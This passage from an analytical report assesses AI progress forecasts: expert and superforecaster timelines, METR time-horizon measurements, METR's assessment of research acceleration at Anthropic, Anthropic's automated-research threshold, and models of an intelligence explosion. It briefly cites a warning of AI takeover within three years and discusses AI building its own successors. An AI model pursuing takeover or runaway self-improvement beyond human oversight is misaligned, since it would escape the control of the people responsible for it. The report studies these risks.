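The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, though this date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. A headline that gives 2050 without the condition puts the experts' forecast about seven years too early.

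The definition is also demanding. A system that beat the best lawyers, programmers and scientists but was a poor primary-school teacher might not qualify, if teaching counts as mainly non-physical. The date also depends on how long doubters take to agree that the milestone has been reached. Someone could therefore expect the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still put this milestone several years later. But definitions can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. Most of the panel evidently doesn't expect research to be automated so soon, or doesn't expect automation to spread quickly from research to everything else.

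Superforecasters seem to have shortened their timelines much more than experts have since 2022. In the tournament, their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. That system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult video game quickly, which is easier than outperforming professionals in every desk job. By 2026, superforecasters gave a date before 2060 for that harder milestone. The comparison is rough, since the panel isn't the same group of people and its date is conditional, but those differences are unlikely to explain a shift of at least a decade.

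Repeating a question lets the panel track such changes more exactly. In 2025 and again in 2026, it rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Over nine months, the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In 2026, experts gave level 10 an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. These figures may be the closest thing to an expert probability of a singularity by 2040, although it would be very hard to judge whether AI's impact was "comparable to the rise of humans".

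### Forecasts of the time horizon

The same survey asked about METR's time horizons, but the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time, instead of the usual 50%. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth expected by the end of the year had appeared in less than three weeks.

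The forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months, which METR had found to be the average rate since 2019. The experts may have extended that trend even though the horizons had been growing faster for some time.

The experts' longer-term forecast is inconsistent with their forecast for 2026, unless they had a particular reason to expect a sudden slowdown after that year. The median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes little more than one doubling, yet the experts allowed three or four years for it. Superforecasters, who said 2028, allowed one or two.

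METR's newer figures can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but for 50% success and on a new, harder set of tasks. The 80% horizon is always shorter. METR also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at that rate since May, it passed eight hours in early October and will be near 14 hours at the end of the year, four times what the panel expected. This projection applies a growth rate from one measure to another, but the true figure would have to be much lower for the panel's forecast to be close.

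### When 23% was not a probability

The panel's first survey contained an error. The survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

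In November 2025 critics noticed that the question was about what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not about how probable each scenario was. The answers were therefore forecasts of vote shares. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain, rather than 55% confident, that the candidate will win.

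The size of the error depends on how much the panel would disagree afterwards. Let p be an expert's probability that rapid progress is the best description of 2030. Let s₁ be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it was, and s₀ the share that would choose it if it wasn't. The share that the expert should expect is

$$p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$$

If everyone always recognises the right scenario, s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, so the expected share equals p. The institute had assumed roughly this. But panellists already disagreed about what AI could do in 2025, so they will probably disagree in 2030 too. An answer of 23% implies that p is about 33% if s₁ is 60% and s₀ is 5%, but only 6% if s₁ is 70% and s₀ is 20%.

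Even this assumes that the expert reported an average. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of an unmistakable singularity and a 49% chance of no progress could reasonably answer either 51%, which is the average share, or 100%, which is the share in the more likely case.

Within weeks, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, who had criticised the models behind *AI 2027*, helped persuade the institute to make the change and later published a full explanation of the mistake.

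Critics also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no lower option, and they may have inferred from the scale that such progress was the minimum. One of the report's authors answered that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is a fair point about the question's logic, but the options could still have affected panellists' expectations.

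In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used very similar scenarios but asked each respondent for their own probabilities, so the results can't be confused with vote shares. On average, economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. If progress were rapid, with AI becoming better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, they expected the American economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

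Those would be large changes, but growth also reached 3.5% after the Second World War. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would exist. The economists could accept Good's machine and still reject the explosion in output that hyperbolic models predict, and we couldn't learn whether they are right by dating AGI more accurately.

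### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, but testing them fairly is difficult. A model's training data may describe the event, or the model may find the answer in a search result updated later. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests models on an automatically renewed set of 1,000 questions about the future, so that nobody knows the answers when the models forecast.

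In 2025, the best AI models still forecast less accurately than the best human forecasters. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores appeared to be better than the human crowd's but were significantly worse than those of a group of experts. On ForecastBench in October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Extending the trend, the Forecasting Research Institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

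By mid-2026 the gap between AI and the best human forecasters had almost closed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* rates the best systems and the best people as too close to tell apart, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. In that spring's Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, people took the top two places and an AI came third. These systems are usually ordinary models run by a program that has them search, gather arguments and combine several estimates. They are also much cheaper than superforecasters. One took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that Americans would have half as many colds by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, another system's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%.

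That agreement doesn't show that any of them is right about 2040. AI forecasters' track records come from questions that resolve within months, so the problem that the 2022 tournament found in people applies to them too. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, encountered this problem when he asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable, and admitted that this was "a bad look".

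AI forecasters may soon provide evidence on whether human ability is near a natural limit, a question singularity writers have mostly argued about in the abstract. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. World events may be so unpredictable that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit, and AI will level off just above them. Or AI may keep improving and far surpass them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander disagrees with them about much else but has found no decisive argument against this prediction, and he expects the answer to be clear within two years.

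## AI speeding up AI research as a declared and a measured threshold

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks AI that outperforms professionals in every desk job is decades away. Since 2025, some AI industry leaders have said that the singularity is close or has already begun. Good's threshold was a machine that could design better machines, so the most relevant evidence is how much AI now speeds up AI research. An outside evaluator tried to measure this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic has a written rule for deciding when the speed-up counts as dramatic.

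### "On the eve of the singularity"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" with the sentence "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

Altman's two statements, that the takeoff had started in 2025 and that the singularity was still to come in 2026, can be consistent. A black hole's singularity lies inside its event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can turn back, so a traveller can cross the horizon before reaching the singularity. But Altman didn't define either term in a way that anyone could measure, so no one could have objected if he had made the statements in the opposite order.

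The essay also made dated predictions, which are easier to judge. Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. The first prediction came true when AI systems helped prove several famous conjectures in 2026. This is only weak evidence for the takeoff, since the prediction would also have come true if AI had proved theorems and then stopped improving.

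In the December interview, Altman said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, and that gross domestic product "may go down" as AI makes things cheaper, even while people's lives get much better. The 2022 forecasting tournament used growth in world output of more than 15% in a year as its measurable version of a singularity, but that test doesn't work for Altman's, which could arrive while measured output shrinks. He wants governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still understand and predict the future. That limit would stop AI short of the threshold beyond which Vinge thought prediction would fail.

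The press has made bolder claims. On 27 November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) announced that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", citing ten days of results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a contested theory of quantum gravity. The article doesn't define the threshold, and it concedes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, which machines would do themselves on Good's account.

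*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) at least describes a mechanism. AI is producing new knowledge, and people use some of it to build better AI. Bauschard thinks this loop is what "singularity" always meant. But engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Good's explosion also requires each round of improvement to lead to enough further improvement to keep the process going, which can't be established from a week of impressive theorems.

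At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The table applies the five questions from the start of this report to each statement.

| Statement | Is the event defined? | Is there a probability? | What produces the timing? | What would count against it? | How has it changed? |
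|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Only the dated predictions, loosely | "Likely" for novel insights | His judgement | No novel insights from AI in 2026 | He now says "on the eve" |
| VentureBeat, November 2026 | No | No | Ten days of results | Nothing named | Too recent |
| Christiano, November 2026 | In outline | "High" | His judgement of how companies train AI | No takeover by late 2029, but only weakly | In 2023 he gave 22%, with no deadline |
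| Altman, December 2026 | No | No | His judgement | Nothing named | Too recent |

Christiano's warning is the closest to a forecast because it has a recognisable event and a deadline, but it lacks a number. "High" is especially hard to interpret for a catastrophe, since many people would call a 10% chance of losing control of the world high. If no takeover happens, a forecast of 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 60% will get 0.36.

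Outsiders can sometimes turn a declaration into a forecast. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities like a Nobel Prize winner's in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* defines this more precisely and puts the chance of it happening by then at about 6%. The author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had also predicted intermediate steps that people could check along the way.

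### Measuring AI by the length of the task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measurement of AI progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI, and record which ones it completes. They then fit a curve to the results. In a simple form, the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

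$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. If b is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a result that AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses to explain the measure. The successor to Opus 4.5 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

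Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, which is longer than 3.6 months because METR measured the 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The two figures therefore don't form a single series. If horizons did double every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours in November implies slightly less than five hours in February, which is below the 5-to-66-hour range METR gave then. Perhaps the February estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests.

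The change of tasks also makes forecasts harder to score. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was for the old tasks, so its closeness to the November figure of 27 hours doesn't show that it was accurate. A forecast about a time horizon should therefore specify the tasks and how to score the forecast if METR replaces them.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. Cotra explains that the old set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long those would take a person instead of timing anyone. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, 32-hour tasks will soon be too easy as well.

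The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the slope of the trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

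ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR recruited better people for the harder tasks. If it did, those people would have finished the hard tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they should. The true horizons would then be growing faster than METR reports.

A larger problem is that the tasks have answers that a computer can check. Companies train AI heavily on such tasks, so progress on them may not carry over to work that requires judgement. In one test of such work in METR's update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress has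 sped up on three measures, but it gives a similar warning because those measures consist largely of programming and mathematics.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with companies' internal figures. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolates from general test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little because each company defines tasks in its own way. But differing definitions probably don't explain all of such a large gap, since real projects are much messier than test tasks.

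The 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, AI at OpenAI would reach any given horizon about 18 months later than expected from the tests, which would delay a forecast but not overturn it. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than predicted from the charts. This claim is more important, but four months is a short time to establish it.

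### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Time horizons measure AI's capabilities, not how much it speeds up research. To study the speed-up directly, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes.

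METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models "around twice" as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The comparison is based on scores on well-specified tasks, which Anthropic combines into a single index. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than the index supports.

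The result depends on the choice of data. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 is too high, because progress since October 2025 would have started from a higher level.

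The 1.9 figure also relies on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at released models could see a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that interpretation implausible.

METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is even harder to check. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

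Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts and which conclusions depended on the removed material.

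The public can therefore examine part of the measurement but has to take the judgement on trust. There are reasons to trust it. METR took no payment, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one of METR's researchers a job during the work, which the researcher declined. The finding also surprised people who had no interest in exaggerating it. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful group might have read it differently.

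### A threshold that counts expectations

Long before METR's visit, Anthropic had written down what it would treat as a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated research that the company can cross in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

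- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

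"Double" here means two years of normal progress in one year. If computing and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would then give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. Anthropic also distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

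This threshold is far better defined than anything in Altman's statements, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its published risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below a factor of 2. It was less certain in a confidential version, which METR read, and called it plausible that the true factor was higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold.

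The public figures don't establish that Anthropic crossed the threshold, although Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, read METR's 5 November assessment as showing that it had. The range around 1.9 includes values well below 2. METR also used a less strict baseline than the policy requires, comparing the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 rather than with the fastest sustained stretch. If that stretch was 20% faster than the average, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

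On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it includes the words "or expect".

That wording makes sense for a safety rule. The policy pairs the threshold with stronger security, fuller records of AI development and outside review of the company's risk reports, all of which take time to arrange. A rule triggered only by an observed doubling could take effect too late, because measuring a rate of progress takes many months.

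The announcement is much weaker evidence that the threshold is here, because it is partly a forecast. Anthropic hasn't said how likely it thinks the doubling is or when it expects it to show up in its data. If progress next year is 1.6 times the old rate, the expectation will have been wrong, but Anthropic will still have met its threshold in November 2026 because it sincerely expected more. The company could fix this by publishing a probability that its index will show a doubling by a stated date. In a securities filing, it has legal reasons not to mislead investors but also reasons to mention every serious risk, so the choice of document doesn't reveal how confident it is.

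### Does faster research run away?

A doubled rate of progress leads to an intelligence explosion only if better AI speeds up research enough to produce still better AI even sooner. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that AI able to design its own successor without people does not yet exist and "is not inevitable".

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for the first step a lot, the second somewhat and the third slightly.

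The second step is where computing power could limit progress. Researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments on large models need chips that better ideas can't instantly supply. Suppose that AI makes researchers' labour x times as productive while computing for experiments stays the same. Economists often write the total effort, relative to before, as

$$E = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

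where ρ measures how well labour can substitute for experiments. As ρ approaches zero, E approaches the square root of x, which is the assumption behind Cotra's estimate that Anthropic's researchers are about ten times as productive. If ρ is negative, effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break.

| Labour productivity | Effort if ρ is near 0 | Effort if ρ is −0.5 | Effort if ρ is −1 |
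|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 | 2 |

In her calculation, algorithms also improve two to three times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the last column, where even unlimited labour can only double the effort. The other two columns fit about equally well at today's levels and differ only later. Davidson agrees, and he thinks the findings refute economists who expected a shortage of computing power to hold research back severely from the start, but not those who expect it to do so later.

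Even that depends on Davidson's assumption that labour has grown faster while computing has not. If computing for experiments has also grown faster, as Tadepalli suggested, labour contributed less, and the outcome in the last column is still possible.

Diminishing returns are a separate obstacle, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Suppose a company's staff and its computing for experiments matter equally, and both used to double every year, which was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. For algorithms to keep improving twice as fast without computing growing any faster, the company's labour has to double three times a year instead of once. Hiring supplies one of those doublings, so AI has to supply the other two, which means its contribution must grow fourfold every year. If AI stops getting more useful to researchers, progress will therefore fall back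 towards its old rate.

However, AI may well keep getting more useful, because better algorithms also make AI systems better researchers. In Davidson's earlier model of the loop, growth runs away if γ, the effect of better AI on research effort, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing for experiments is fixed, γ is half what it would be if only labour mattered. The estimate for linear programming put the returns to research, which are γ divided by β, between 0.82 and 2.42. Halving that range gives 0.41 to 1.21, which is mostly below the 1 needed for a runaway. But this assumes that doubling A only doubles research labour. If it quadruples the labour, because the AI researchers become better as well as more numerous, γ returns to its old value and a runaway is again more likely than not.

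Davidson reads METR's report as supporting the more optimistic assumption, since a moderate increase in capability seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour. This is the best new evidence for an explosion, though it comes from one company over about a year. Davidson also notes that some algorithms might work only at a larger scale, a possibility the earlier model ignores. If so, researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to discover the next improvement, however clever the AI helping them.

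Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against the sceptics, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it, so outsiders can't tell whether METR tested for the later kind of bottleneck. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". He adds that even without one, fully automated research would make progress two or three times as fast, and he doesn't think society could cope with that.

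The competing views predict different things for the coming year. If the acceleration is compounding, Anthropic's index should rise well over twice as fast as it did before October 2025, perhaps three times as fast. If AI has given research a lasting boost that isn't growing, the ratio of the new rate to the old should stay near 1.9, and if AI's usefulness to researchers stalls, the ratio should fall. METR or Anthropic could attach probabilities to these outcomes now. They would have to choose the tests carefully, because models already score close to the maximum on many tests in the index, and an index near its ceiling would show a slowdown even during runaway acceleration.
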